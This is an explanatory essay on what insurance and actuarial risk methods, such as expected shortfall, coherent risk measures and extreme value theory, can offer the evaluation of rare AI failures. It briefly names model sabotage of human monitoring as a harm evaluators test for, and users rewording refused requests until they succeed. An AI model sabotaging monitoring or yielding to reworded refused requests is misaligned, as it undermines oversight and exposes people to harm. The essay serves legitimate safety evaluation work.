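# What insurance and actuarial methods for rare, large losses can and cannot offer AI evaluation

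## How do insurers estimate rare, large losses?

An insurer takes a payment now, the premium, and promises to pay for certain losses if they happen later. Actuaries estimate those losses in advance, including some so large and rare that few records of them exist, such as an earthquake under a city or a drug that injures thousands of patients. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face a similar problem. They can try a model on thousands or perhaps millions of inputs before its release, and the public may then send it billions. Some researchers have begun to use actuarial methods to estimate from those tests how a model will behave at the larger scale. Whether the methods work for AI depends on their assumptions, which are easiest to see in ordinary insurance.

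### Frequency, severity and exposure

Actuaries usually estimate frequency, which is how often losses occur in a given period, separately from severity, which is how large they are. In an example from *Basic Ratemaking*, a standard textbook (Werner and Modlin, 2016), 7,500 claims cost $18.75 million, so the average severity is $2,500.

To interpret a count of claims, an insurer also needs to know the exposure, which is the amount of activity or property that could have suffered loss. In motor insurance, the unit of exposure is the car-year, meaning one car covered for one year. Werner and Modlin note that in American workers' compensation it is typically $100 of annual payroll. By the criteria in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001), a good unit tracks the potential for loss, responds when that potential changes, and can be determined by an insurer in practice. These criteria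 can conflict. For product liability, the number of products in use might be the best unit, but insurers usually can't count them.

The total loss over a period is then a sum:

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Here N is the random number of losses, and each X is the random size of one loss. The Actuarial Community's short course *Aggregate Loss Models* (2021) covers the standard version, which assumes that the sizes are independent of each other and of N, and that they all come from the same distribution. The average total is then the average number of losses times their average size, E(S) = E(N) × E(X). The variance, which measures how much the total varies around its average, is E(N)Var(X) + Var(N)E(X)².

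Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 cars for a year and expects 500 claims. The number of claims follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for independent events, so its variance equals its mean. Of these claims, 99% cost $2,000 each and 1% cost $52,000 each, perhaps because somebody was hurt. The average claim is $2,500, so the expected loss is $1.25 million, or $125 a car. The variance formula gives a standard deviation of about $124,500 for the total loss. If the insurer adds two standard deviations as a margin for bad years, it needs roughly $1.5 million, or $150 a car, before expenses and profit. Claims would still exceed that amount in about one year in thirty.

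The insurer expects only five large claims a year. They make up about a fifth of the expected cost but nearly nine-tenths of the variance, so they are the main reason for the margin.

If the insurer grows to a million cars, the expected loss rises a hundredfold to $125 million, but the standard deviation rises only tenfold, so the same two-standard-deviation margin shrinks from 20% of the expected loss to 2%. In *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (1984), Baruch Berliner, an actuarial writer at the reinsurer Swiss Re, treated it as an apparent paradox that an insurer becomes steadier as it takes on more uncertainties. He called the underlying principle the main reason insurance can exist. He also listed the conditions it requires, including enough claims, adequate premiums, sufficient independence between risks, and control of accumulation, which is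 the build-up of many exposures that one cause could damage at once.

Accumulation is on the list because a single event, such as a hailstorm, can damage many insured cars at once. Suppose all the cars are in one region, and each year there is a 1% chance of a storm that does $2,500 of damage to a fifth of them. This adds only $5 per car to the expected annual loss. But in a year when the storm happens, it alone costs four times the normal annual total, whether the insurer covers ten thousand cars in the region or a million.

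### The tail

An average and a margin both summarize the loss distribution, which gives the probability of every size of loss over a stated period or number of uses. The tail of the distribution covers the rarest and largest losses. Actuaries often describe a point in the tail by its return period, the average time between losses of at least that size. In the motor example without hail, a year with $1.5 million in losses has a return period of about thirty years. The actual time between such losses can be much shorter or longer than the average. A hundred-year loss has a 1% chance of occurring each year, so there is about a 37% chance that a century passes without one. For an AI model, it can be more natural to measure return periods in uses than in years.

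Real losses often have much heavier tails than the motor example. *Aggregate Loss Models* includes data from a Wisconsin property fund, where 403 of 1,110 policyholders had losses in 2010. The median loss among the 403 was $9,378 and the mean was $90,966, nearly ten times as much. One policyholder lost $12.9 million, about 35% of the fund's total for the year. Without that policyholder, the mean falls to about $59,000. The gap is wider for computer-related losses. In *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015) collected 994 publicly reported incidents with a median loss of $1.87 million and a mean of $40.5 million, more than 20 times as much. The largest, $13.3 billion laundered through a branch of the Bank of China, makes up a third of the total. An analyst whose records missed that one case would have calculated a mean of about $27 million from the other 993.

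Three tools for handling rare, large losses recur in the AI literature. Risk measures, such as expected shortfall, summarize a loss distribution as a single number that people can compare or set limits on. Extreme value theory is the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, and analysts use it to extrapolate to losses bigger than any they have observed. Catastrophe models simulate many possible events, such as storms of various strengths and paths, and estimate the losses each would cause for a given set of exposures.

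### The gap between a test and a deployment

In an AI evaluation, researchers give a model a set of inputs and score its outputs. Some evaluations measure skill, but the relevant ones here look for harmful behaviour, such as providing information about deadly weapons or sabotaging human attempts to monitor the model. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes the difficulty as one of scale, because an evaluation might use thousands of examples while a deployed model might process billions of queries a day.

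If a failure occurs on one query in a hundred million, a test of a million queries has a 99% chance of producing no such failures. Ten billion queries will produce about a hundred, and a system that receives billions of queries a day could reach that number within days of release. To see even one failure on average, testers would need to run a hundred million queries, assuming those queries resemble the ones real users will send.

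Actuaries also estimate the severity of losses, not just their frequency. Most of the hundred failures may do no harm, because the user ignores the answer or could have found it in a library, but a single one might do enormous damage. An evaluation that counts bad outputs measures something like the number of claims, but not their size.

Forecasts tend to use queries as the exposure unit because they are easy to count. But under the textbook rule taught by BattleActs, a study site for actuarial exams, two exposures should carry twice the expected loss of one, all else equal. Queries fit this rule poorly. A request for a soup recipe and an instruction to a software agent with access to a company's bank account each count as one query, though the second could cause a much larger loss. As with product liability, nobody may be able to reliably measure the unit that would track harm best, which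 is perhaps the number of consequential actions a model takes.

### When actuarial estimates work

The usual checklist for whether a risk is insurable comes from Berliner's 1982 book on the limits of insurability. Biener and colleagues use a version with nine criteria. Five are actuarial: losses should be independent and predictable, the largest possible loss manageable, the average loss moderate, loss events numerous enough, and gaps in information between insurer and customer not too severe. Those gaps matter because customers may take less care once they have cover, and the riskiest customers may be the keenest to buy. The other four concern affordable premiums, acceptable limits on cover, public policy and the law. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses the list to six criteria for its study of AI cover.

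Much of Berliner's list of insurability criteria concerns whether a market can function. His actuarial criteria bear on whether anyone can estimate the losses, and they come down to roughly four conditions: many comparable past losses, a stable process that produces them, little dependence between them, and a hazard that does not react to the insurer's measures. A fifth condition, that people can measure the harm in money, is explicit in textbook lists such as O'Reilly's *Characteristics of an Ideally Insurable Risk*, which requires a loss to be determinable and measurable. Motor insurance comes close to meeting all five, while hurricane insurance meets some of them only in part.

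| Condition | Motor insurance | Hurricane insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Many comparable past losses | Met: a large insurer sees thousands of claims a year | In part: severe storms on any one coast are few |
| Stable process | Mostly: traffic and repair costs drift, and actuaries can adjust | In part: the climate and coastal building both change |
| Largely independent losses | Mostly: one crash seldom causes another | Poorly: one storm damages thousands of houses |
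| Hazard that does not react | Mostly: some drivers take less care or inflate claims | Met for the storm itself, less so for owners who build in its path |
| Harm measurable in money | Mostly: repair bills are clear, injuries harder to value | Mostly, for damage to property |

Even in motor insurance, the process that produces losses changes over time. Actuaries adjust past losses before using them, and Werner and Modlin list inflation, new laws and a changing mix of customers among the reasons. To count as stable, the process has to change slowly enough, or visibly enough, for these adjustments to keep up. Hurricanes are insurable even though they fall short on several conditions. Insurers supplement the thin record with physical knowledge of storms, spread their exposure across regions and pass part of the risk to reinsurers.

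Cyber risk resembles AI risk more closely, and Biener and colleagues assessed it against the criteria for insurability. They found that firms run similar systems with the same weaknesses, that data were scarce, and that the risk could change so suddenly that historical losses might be misleading. About 17% of the incidents in their sample involved losses at more than one firm. They still judged the largest possible loss to be manageable, partly because past cyber losses were smaller than other operational losses. That inference looks weak, because the largest past loss from a new and growing hazard is a poor guide to how large its losses can be. Their records end in September 2009, eight years before the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world.

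AI systems strain the same conditions, in places more severely. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, writes that alignment, which means keeping a capable system's objectives and behaviour compatible with human values, lacks actuarial base rates, well-defined failure modes and stationary dynamics. Leung and colleagues single out dependence between losses, since one faulty foundation model (a general model on which many companies build products) could cause losses at all of those companies together. The hazard also reacts to safeguards, because some users rewrite a refused request until it works.

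*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same sum of N random losses and raises a more basic difficulty, which is that the sum presupposes some knowledge of what can go wrong. A regulator worried that a new drug may harm the liver knows what liver damage looks like and what it costs, and has only to estimate how often it will happen. With the most advanced AI models, nobody may have imagined some of the relevant harms yet, so nobody can assign those harms a frequency.

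These objections apply most strongly to catastrophic harms. The motor insurer's methods may work quite well for frequent errors that have a modest cost and that a company can count, such as a customer-service model quoting the wrong refund policy.

### Pricing a loss and preventing it

Insurers and AI evaluators want different things from an estimate. An insurer uses it to set a premium and to decide how much capital to hold. In Werner and Modlin's account, the premium should cover expected losses, the cost of handling claims, other expenses and a profit, while the capital covers the shortfall if the premium proves too small. The insurer doesn't need to know which drivers will crash, or even why they crash, as long as its estimate of the average loss is about right. If the estimate is too low one year, the insurer can charge more the next.

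An insurer can also cap what it pays, which makes the risk easier to insure but doesn't reduce the harm. With a limit of $50 million per policy, insurance would have fully covered 92% of the cyber incidents in Biener and colleagues' sample. For each of the rest, including the $13.3 billion case, the insurer would have paid only $50 million.

An evaluator has to decide whether to release a model or add safeguards first. Anthropic says its forecasts are meant to help with this decision, so that developers can act before deployment. Losses above the cap may matter most for this decision. The evaluator also needs to know what could cause them, because a safeguard has to block something specific. A harm with a one in 10,000 chance each year and a cost of $10 billion has an expected loss of $1 million a year, which is small for a large AI company. An insurer that accepted the full risk would need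 to be able to pay $10 billion. An evaluator would have to ask whether the company should take that risk at all, which is harder to answer if much of the cost consists of deaths.

Navaie states the preventive aim in its strongest form, describing the mission as ensuring that catastrophic failures never occur. No test can establish that, and Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system. Some risk will remain at release, and the need to judge its size is the best reason for evaluators to look at actuarial methods. Carpenter and colleagues propose one way to use these methods without selling insurance. Underwriters would estimate the probabilities and costs of imagined catastrophes, and the people who make decisions about AI would use the estimates.

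An insurer that underestimates a rare, large loss loses money, but it can draw on its capital and correct the price. An AI evaluator is trying to prevent harm rather than price it, and one who underestimates the risk has approved a model that people are already using. If the harm is irreversible, financial reserves can't undo it.

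## Which number should summarise a model's worst outcomes?

A whole loss distribution is too detailed to compare across models or write into a release rule, so evaluators need a risk measure to summarise it. The simplest is the average, but it is the same for a system that always loses 4 and one with a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise no loss. Value at risk and expected shortfall describe the bad outcomes, and the two can differ greatly for the same system.

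### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that outcomes exceed with only a stated small probability. At 95%, it is the smallest number x for which P(L > x) ≤ 5%, where L is the loss. Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes. AI papers often call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that the two names stand for the same quantity. It equals the average of VaR over the whole tail:

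ES = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u du

Here α is the share of outcomes in the tail, such as 5%, and VaR_u is the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ u.

If a system has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing, its VaR at 95% is 0, because the chance of any loss is below 5%. Its expected shortfall is 80, because the worst 5% of outcomes include the 4% that lose 100 and another 1% that lose nothing. If the possible loss grew from 100 to a million, VaR would still be 0, but expected shortfall would rise to 800,000. VaR is also sensitive to the chosen level. With the original loss of 100, it jumps from 0 at 96% to 100 at 96.1%, while expected shortfall rises smoothly from 80 at 95% to 100 at 96%.

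If we add a second, independent system with the same 4% chance of losing 100, there is a 92.16% chance that neither fails, a 7.68% chance that exactly one fails and a 0.16% chance that both fail. The chance of some loss is now 7.84%, so the VaR of the pair is 100, even though each system alone has a VaR of 0. The worst 5% of outcomes are the 0.16% that lose 200 and a further 4.84% that lose 100, which gives an expected shortfall of 103.2.

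| Measure, at 95% | One system | Two systems, figures added | Two systems, measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Expected shortfall | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |
| Mean of losses at or above VaR | 4 | 8 | about 102 |
| Worst case | 100 | 200 | 200 |

A company with a VaR limit could exploit this by splitting one risky deployment into several smaller ones, each with less than a 5% chance of a loss. Each would have a VaR of 0 and pass the limit.

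### The four axioms, for money and for other harm

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all four. In the table, ρ is the risk measure and larger losses are worse.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If L₁ ≤ L₂ in every outcome, ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂) | A system that never does more harm than another is no riskier |
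| Translation invariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c | A certain extra loss raises the risk by exactly that loss |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(bL) = bρ(L) for b ≥ 0 | Multiplying every loss multiplies the risk by the same factor |
| Subadditivity | ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) | Pooling risks never raises the total |

VaR satisfies the first three but can violate the last, as the two systems show. Acerbi and Tasche proved that expected shortfall satisfies all four.

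The theory developed around the question of how much capital a financial firm should hold, which surveys such as *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) still address. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) applied the axioms to robots. They imagine an agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit ρ(L) before the robot may operate, to cover the costs of accidents. They start with an additional axiom, before the other four, that costs are measured in money. Much of the harm that worries AI evaluators has no agreed price, and without one, some of the axioms hold up better than others.

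Monotonicity applies best to AI evaluation because it requires only that an evaluator can tell, for each outcome, which of two systems did more harm. This is usually possible when the harms are of the same kind, but harder when one system leaks medical records and the other gives bad medical advice.

When ρ(L) is the deposit required against a loss L, translation invariance means that a certain extra cost of $10 raises the deposit by $10, and that holding a deposit of ρ(L) brings the remaining risk to zero. If L counts injuries instead of money, ten certain extra injuries still raise ρ(L) by ten, but no reserve can offset them. ρ(L) can still be used to rank systems or serve as a limit, but not to decide how much to set aside.

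Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity as a change of units, such as dollars to cents, which is hard to dispute. But the axiom also implies that a disaster ten times as large is only ten times as risky, which is a stronger claim. An accident that kills 10,000 people might be more than ten times as bad as one that kills 1,000, if it overwhelms the hospitals. The actuarial paper *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a system that prices each consequential action by a software agent before it happens. It uses an entropic risk measure, which breaks positive homogeneity. The usual form is (1/θ) ln E[e^(θL)], where θ sets the aversion to large losses. With θ = 0.01, the example system has a risk of 6.6, and doubling its possible loss to 200 more than triples the risk, to 22.8.

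Subadditivity makes sense for any harm that people can add up, such as dollars or injuries. Majumdar and Pavone explain it as one robot making up for another's failure, but expected shortfall satisfies it even when neither system can compensate for the other. If the two example systems always failed together, as copies of one model might, expected shortfall would be 160, exactly the sum of their separate values. VaR would be 0, which would make that pair look safer than the independent one. The axiom doesn't cover interaction between systems. If a failure in one system disables the safeguards on another, the joint harm is larger than L₁ + L₂, and a measure that adds the separate figures will understate it.

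The axioms leave a wide choice, since the average and the worst case are coherent too. Majumdar and Pavone add two more conditions. Pooling losses that always rise and fall together should not reduce the measured risk, and the measure should depend only on the distribution of losses. The measures that satisfy all six conditions are distortion risk measures, which are weighted averages of VaR across all levels, with weights that never shrink as the losses get worse. The average weights every level equally, expected shortfall weights only the tail, and the worst case puts all the weight on the largest loss. None of the conditions determines how far into the tail to look. Depending only on the distribution is also a drawback outside finance, because the measure is the same whether a system's injuries fall on many groups of people or always on the same one.

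### A shortcut that breaks the measure

A common shortcut defines expected shortfall as the mean of all losses at or above VaR. This gives the right answer when losses vary continuously, but it can fail when many outcomes share the same loss. For one example system, VaR is 0 and no outcome is below 0, so the shortcut returns the ordinary average, 4. For the pair it returns about 102, far more than the sum of the two systems' separate results, so the shortcut also breaks subadditivity.

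Acerbi and Tasche made the point with a similar example of two bonds that never default together. With the same 4% chance of losing 100 on each bond, the shortcut gives 4 for each and 100 for the two together, while expected shortfall gives 80 for each and 100 for the two together.

The shortcut appears in current AI work. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, state it as their definition, though they train their models with a different formula that is correct. Written for losses, it is

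ES = min over s of { s + E[max(L − s, 0)] / α }

For the example system, the minimum is at s = 0, which gives 4/0.05 = 80. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), which scores language models for social harm, also uses the shortcut. This probably matters little on its data, because the scores are finely graded and the shortcut adds only about one prompt to the tail. It could matter a great deal on a pass-or-fail test. If a model fails 27 of 901 prompts, the shortcut gives 0.03, which is the failure rate, while the expected shortfall is 0.60.

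### Expected shortfall on a language-model benchmark

SHARP is a useful test of what expected shortfall adds in practice. Abhishek and colleagues gave eleven models, released in 2024 and 2025, the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects and collected one response to each. Three AI judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored every response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers combined the judges' scores into a number h between 0 and 1 for each category, and then into a total they call cumulative log-risk:

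L = −Σ ln(1 − h + 0.000001)

A response that scores 0.5 in all four categories has a total of 2.8, and one that scores 0.9 in all four has a total of 9.2. Each model's headline figure is the expected shortfall of L at 95%, calculated from its worst 45 or so prompts. It ranges from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B.

The results reported by Abhishek and colleagues don't support their claims that averages hide these differences and that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. In every pair of models whose expected shortfalls differ by a factor of two or more, the averages differ by a factor of at least 2.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have nearly the same average, 0.45 and 0.46, and their expected shortfalls are 3.78 and 3.50. Those two swap places when models are ranked by expected shortfall instead of the average, and the other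 nine keep theirs. The paper also presents gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as a case where using the tail measure reverses a decision, but they rank seventh and eighth on both measures.

The averages vary more than the expected shortfalls in relative terms, though less in absolute terms. The largest average is nearly 14 times the smallest, while the largest expected shortfall is five times the smallest.

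The tail figure contains some information the ranking doesn't show. The worst 5% of prompts account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total score, but only about a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. Fixing a few dozen cases would therefore remove most of Sonnet's measured harm, but not Llama's.

Expected shortfall is also less certain than the average because it is estimated from only the few prompts in the tail. Abhishek and colleagues resampled the prompts 10,000 times, which gave Llama 3.1 405B a 95% interval of 6.89 to 10.17 for expected shortfall and 2.00 to 2.31 for the average. For 11 of the 55 pairs of models, they could not tell which model had the worse tail. Two of the three judges were also models under test. Dropping either one reversed the order of only three pairs, but there were no human ratings to check whether the three judges share a bias.

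The deeper problem is that the scores are ordinal, according to Abhishek and colleagues, so a higher score means a worse response but a doubled score need not mean twice the harm. Expected shortfall is an average, and averaging requires more than a ranking. The researchers also report the tail on a scale from 0 to 1, which puts individual responses in the same order as log-risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lower expected shortfall on the log scale (3.87 against 3.90 for Qwen3), but Qwen3 has the lower one on the 0-to-1 scale (0.967 against 0.971). This reversal comes purely from the change of scale, though both gaps are far too small to be meaningful.

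The log scale also gives great weight to perfect scores. A top score in one category adds 13.8 to a response's total. That figure comes entirely from the tiny constant included in the formula to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With a constant of 0.001, it would be 6.9.

VaR doesn't have this problem. It depends only on the order of the responses, so any relabelling that preserves their order also preserves the ranking of the models. For ordinal scores, VaR is arguably the better founded of the two measures, even though it isn't subadditive.

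### Keeping the tail below a limit

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use expected shortfall to control a model's output rather than to rank models. They treat human ratings of harm as the truth and an automatic score as a cheap substitute, and look for a cut-off on the automatic score that keeps the human-rated harm within a target. The model itself needs no retraining. The procedure works as follows:

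1. Draw a sample of prompts from the population the model will face, and generate a set of candidate responses to each.
2. Have people rate the harm in every candidate, and run the automatic scorer on them too.
3. For each possible cut-off, keep the candidates whose automatic score falls below it, and record the worst human rating among them. A prompt with no candidates left counts as zero, because the model would decline to answer.
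4. For each cut-off, estimate the expected shortfall of these worst ratings across the prompts, and add a margin for sampling error. At 95% confidence the margin is 1.645 standard errors.
5. Choose the highest cut-off for which the estimate plus the margin is within the target, provided the same is true of every lower cut-off.
6. In deployment, generate responses until one scores below the cut-off, and return that one.

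If the target is 0.25 and a cut-off has an estimated expected shortfall of 0.23 with a standard error of 0.01, the cut-off passes because the estimate plus the margin is about 0.246, which is below the target. The method also works for VaR and other weighted averages of VaR.

The method guarantees that, in at least 95% of calibration samples, the true expected shortfall of human-rated harm will be within the target. This requires no assumption about how the language model works or how good the automatic scorer is. If the scorer is poor, the cut-off has to be strict, so the model has to generate more responses before one passes.

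The guarantee requires the calibration prompts to be independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if that distribution changes. It is also approximate, because the main theorem holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit, although they promise guarantees for finite samples in their introduction. They compare it with two more cautious versions that do hold for finite samples but set stricter cut-offs.

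The researchers took 10,000 prompts from a toxicity dataset and generated 40 responses to each with the small model LLaMA 2 7B. They used Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, in place of people, and a copy they had retrained on skewed data in place of the imperfect automatic scorer. They set the cut-off on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. All three versions kept the expected shortfall below the target, and the approximate one needed the fewest extra responses.

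This is good evidence that the statistics work when the assumption holds, which it did here because both sets of prompts came from the same dataset. It isn't evidence about human judgement or rare harm. The tails in the experiments were the worst half, quarter and tenth of prompts, and a sample of 6,000 prompts would most likely contain nothing from the worst one in a million.

### Checking a forecast afterwards

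Banks backtest their risk forecasts by comparing them with the losses that followed. This is simple for VaR, because about 5% of later losses should exceed a correct 95% figure. Expected shortfall has no such count, and for some years critics argued that nobody could properly backtest it.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, made the objection precise by showing that expected shortfall is not elicitable, meaning that no scoring rule gives its true value the best expected score. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) lists the standard rules for statistics that are elicitable: squared error for the average, absolute error for the median, and a weighted absolute error for a quantile such as VaR.

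To see why, suppose system A always loses 80, and system B is the example system, with its 4% chance of losing 100. Both have an expected shortfall of 80, so a valid scoring rule would have to make 80 the best forecast for each. Now suppose a coin toss decides which system runs. The expected score of any forecast is the average of its expected scores for A and B, so 80 must still be the best forecast. But the combined distribution has a 2% chance of a loss of 100 and a 50% chance of a loss of 80, which makes its expected shortfall 88, so the rule would give the best expected score to the wrong forecast.

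This matters when someone chooses between forecasters. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that scoring forecasts with an unsuitable rule can seriously mislead people about which forecasts are good. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) makes a similar case for elicitable measures.

The main reply, Fissler and Ziegel's *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015), proved that VaR and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions, so a forecaster who states both numbers can be scored on both. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014), in a version revised after that proof, treats the original objection as resolved. But it says it is unclear how to apply the theory to real losses, which arrive one after another, each from a slightly different distribution.

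Another option is the expectile, which minimises a weighted squared error. It is both coherent and elicitable when losses above the forecast get more weight than losses below it. With weights of 0.95 above and 0.05 below, the expectile in the example is about 44 for one system and 63 for the pair. But it has no plain meaning like "the average of the worst 5%", which makes it hard to use in a public safety rule.

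For AI, I expect rating the harm of responses to be a bigger obstacle than the theory of scoring forecasts. A bank has about 250 trading days a year to compare with its forecasts, and it knows its profit or loss on each. A popular model produces far more than 250 responses a minute, but nobody knows how much harm most of them did.

### Which prompts, and in what unit?

An expected shortfall describes the worst scores on a particular set of prompts, so it depends on which prompts are in the set. In Abhishek and colleagues' data, the choice of prompt explains 26% of the variation in scores and the choice of model only 14%. Their prompts are all sensitive. Suppose such prompts make up 1% of real traffic and everything else scores zero. The worst 5% of traffic then includes every sensitive prompt along with many harmless ones, and the expected shortfall is one-fifth of the test average. For Llama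 3.1 405B, it falls from 8.40 to 0.43, and the models rank exactly as they do by average. To measure the worst 5% of sensitive prompts, an evaluator would have to set the level at 99.95% of all traffic.

Expected shortfall partly meets this objection. Artzner and colleagues showed that a coherent risk measure can be built by taking a set of scenarios, each with its own probabilities, and using the highest average loss among them. For expected shortfall at 95%, the scenarios are all the reweightings that make no outcome more than 20 times as likely as before. In the example, the chance of failure rises from 4% to 80%, and the average loss becomes 80. So a test's expected shortfall is also the highest average harm in any deployment that uses the same prompts, with none more than 20 times as common as in the test. This covers moderate changes in what users ask, but not prompts that were missing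 from the test, or a user who finds a prompt that causes failure and sends it often enough to exceed that limit.

Evaluators also have to decide whether the tail consists of prompts or of responses. Liu and colleagues average the worst responses to each prompt, then average the results over prompts. They train one model whose caution users can adjust, and report that it does about as well as separate models trained for each level of caution. But suppose one prompt in a thousand always produces a loss of 100 and the others never produce any. Their method gives 0.1, while the expected shortfall over all responses is 2.

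Choosing a unit of harm is harder, because a privacy breach and a physical injury can't be meaningfully averaged until someone puts them on one scale. Money can be that scale for some agents. Chen's pricing system covers refunds, payments and database changes, where the cost of a mistake is often known. But it sends actions that bind outside parties, such as legal filings, to a human, on the ground that no budget can price their reversal.

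When harms have no common unit, evaluators can report a separate expected shortfall for each kind, in dollars lost or people injured. They can also limit the probability that harm exceeds a stated threshold. Majumdar and Pavone consider such limits suitable for yes-or-no events like collisions, but point out that they don't account for how far a loss exceeds the threshold. This limitation may be acceptable for catastrophic harm, since people can often agree that an outcome is intolerable without agreeing on how bad it is.

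### The levels that regulators use

Financial regulators use different measures and levels. Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers, uses VaR at 99.5% over one year, which is a loss with a 200-year return period. The Swiss Solvency Test uses expected shortfall at 99%, also over one year. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced VaR at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5% for banks' market risk. These two measures are almost equal under a normal distribution, so the change matters mainly when tails are heavier than normal. If the tails are heavy enough, expected shortfall is infinite at every level.

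Regulators apply these levels to a firm's total loss over a period, while the 95% common in AI papers applies to single prompts or responses, so the higher levels are not necessarily stricter. When errors are frequent, minor and independent, the yearly total stays close to the average loss per use multiplied by the number of uses, as it does for an insurer with a million cars, and the average is the number to watch. The tail of single responses matters when one response can do serious harm by itself, and 95% is a very low level for that purpose. A model that answers a billion queries a day has fifty million of them in its worst 5%, and a single one might cause a catastrophe.

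## How can a small test forecast the worst case in deployment?

Expected shortfall and VaR summarise a tail that somebody has already measured. A test of a thousand queries will almost certainly not include the worst query of a billion, so an evaluator has to extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the test. Engineers who design flood defences have the same problem when they have seventy years of water-level records and need a wall that will hold against a thousand-year flood. They use extreme value theory, and in February 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to apply it to language models.

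### Two theorems about extremes

Suppose an engineer divides a long record into years and keeps only the highest water level from each. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns such block maxima, and it assumes independent values from a single distribution. If the maxima settle into any stable shape as the blocks get longer (after suitable shifting and rescaling), that shape is a generalised extreme value distribution:

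P(M ≤ z) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

M is the highest value in a block, μ sets the location, σ sets the scale, and ξ (xi) sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp{−e^(−(z − μ)/σ)}, the Gumbel distribution. The result resembles the central limit theorem, which explains why averages tend to follow a normal distribution even when the individual values don't.

If the yearly maxima follow a Gumbel distribution with μ = 3 metres and σ = 0.3 metres, the thousand-year flood is about 5.1 metres. Raising the shape parameter ξ from 0 to 0.1 increases that to about 6.0 metres but hardly changes the level in a typical year. An error of this size in ξ would be very hard to detect from seventy years of records, yet it changes the required height of the wall by almost a metre.

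Block maxima waste data, because a year with three great storms contributes only one number. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem uses every value above a high threshold u instead. As the threshold rises, the excesses over it approach a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ is 0, this becomes e^(−y/σ). The two theorems cover the same class of distributions and share the same ξ, but the scale σ generally differs between the two formulas. *Indirect Statistical Inference with Guaranteed Necessity and Sufficiency* (2025) notes that ξ does not depend on the length of the blocks.

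Estimating large fire claims is a classic use of the second theorem. Suppose an insurer has had 100 claims above $1 million in 20 years, or five a year, and fits ξ = 0.5 and σ = $1 million to the excesses. A claim that happens once a century on average is one in 500 of the claims above $1 million, so the insurer solves (1 + 0.5y)^(−2) = 1/500, where y is the excess over $1 million, in millions of dollars. This gives y = 42.7, or a total claim of about $44 million. The largest claim in the 20 years of records would probably be closer to $19 million. Analysts have applied the same method to cyber losses, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026).

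*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the trade-off in choosing a threshold. The theorem may not be a good approximation at a low threshold, but raising the threshold to improve the approximation leaves very little data to fit.

### What the shape parameter controls

If ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. If it is 0, the tail falls off exponentially or in a similar way, as it does for the normal distribution. If it is positive, the tail follows a power law, so very large losses are much more common.

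The value of ξ also determines how far expected shortfall exceeds VaR. As *A sub-asymptotic model for bivariate threshold exceedances* (2026) sets out, excesses over any higher threshold u + v are again generalised Pareto, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξv. The mean excess is the scale divided by 1 − ξ, so placing the higher threshold at the VaR gives

ES = VaR + [σ + ξ(VaR − u)] / (1 − ξ)

Far in the tail, VaR is so large that σ and u hardly matter. The ratio of expected shortfall to VaR therefore approaches 1/(1 − ξ) for 0 ≤ ξ < 1.

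| ξ | Expected shortfall divided by VaR, far in the tail | Effect of a ten times longer return period on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential tail) | 1 | Adds a fixed amount |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | Doubles it |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | Multiplies it by 5 |
| 1 | Infinite | Multiplies it by 10 |

When ξ is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite. Any sample still has a finite average, so an analyst can calculate an expected shortfall from it without noticing the problem. But the figure tends to rise as more data arrive, because occasionally a new loss is about as large as all the earlier ones combined. The variance is already infinite once ξ reaches 0.5, so the calculation that let the motor insurer reduce its margin as it covered more cars no longer works.

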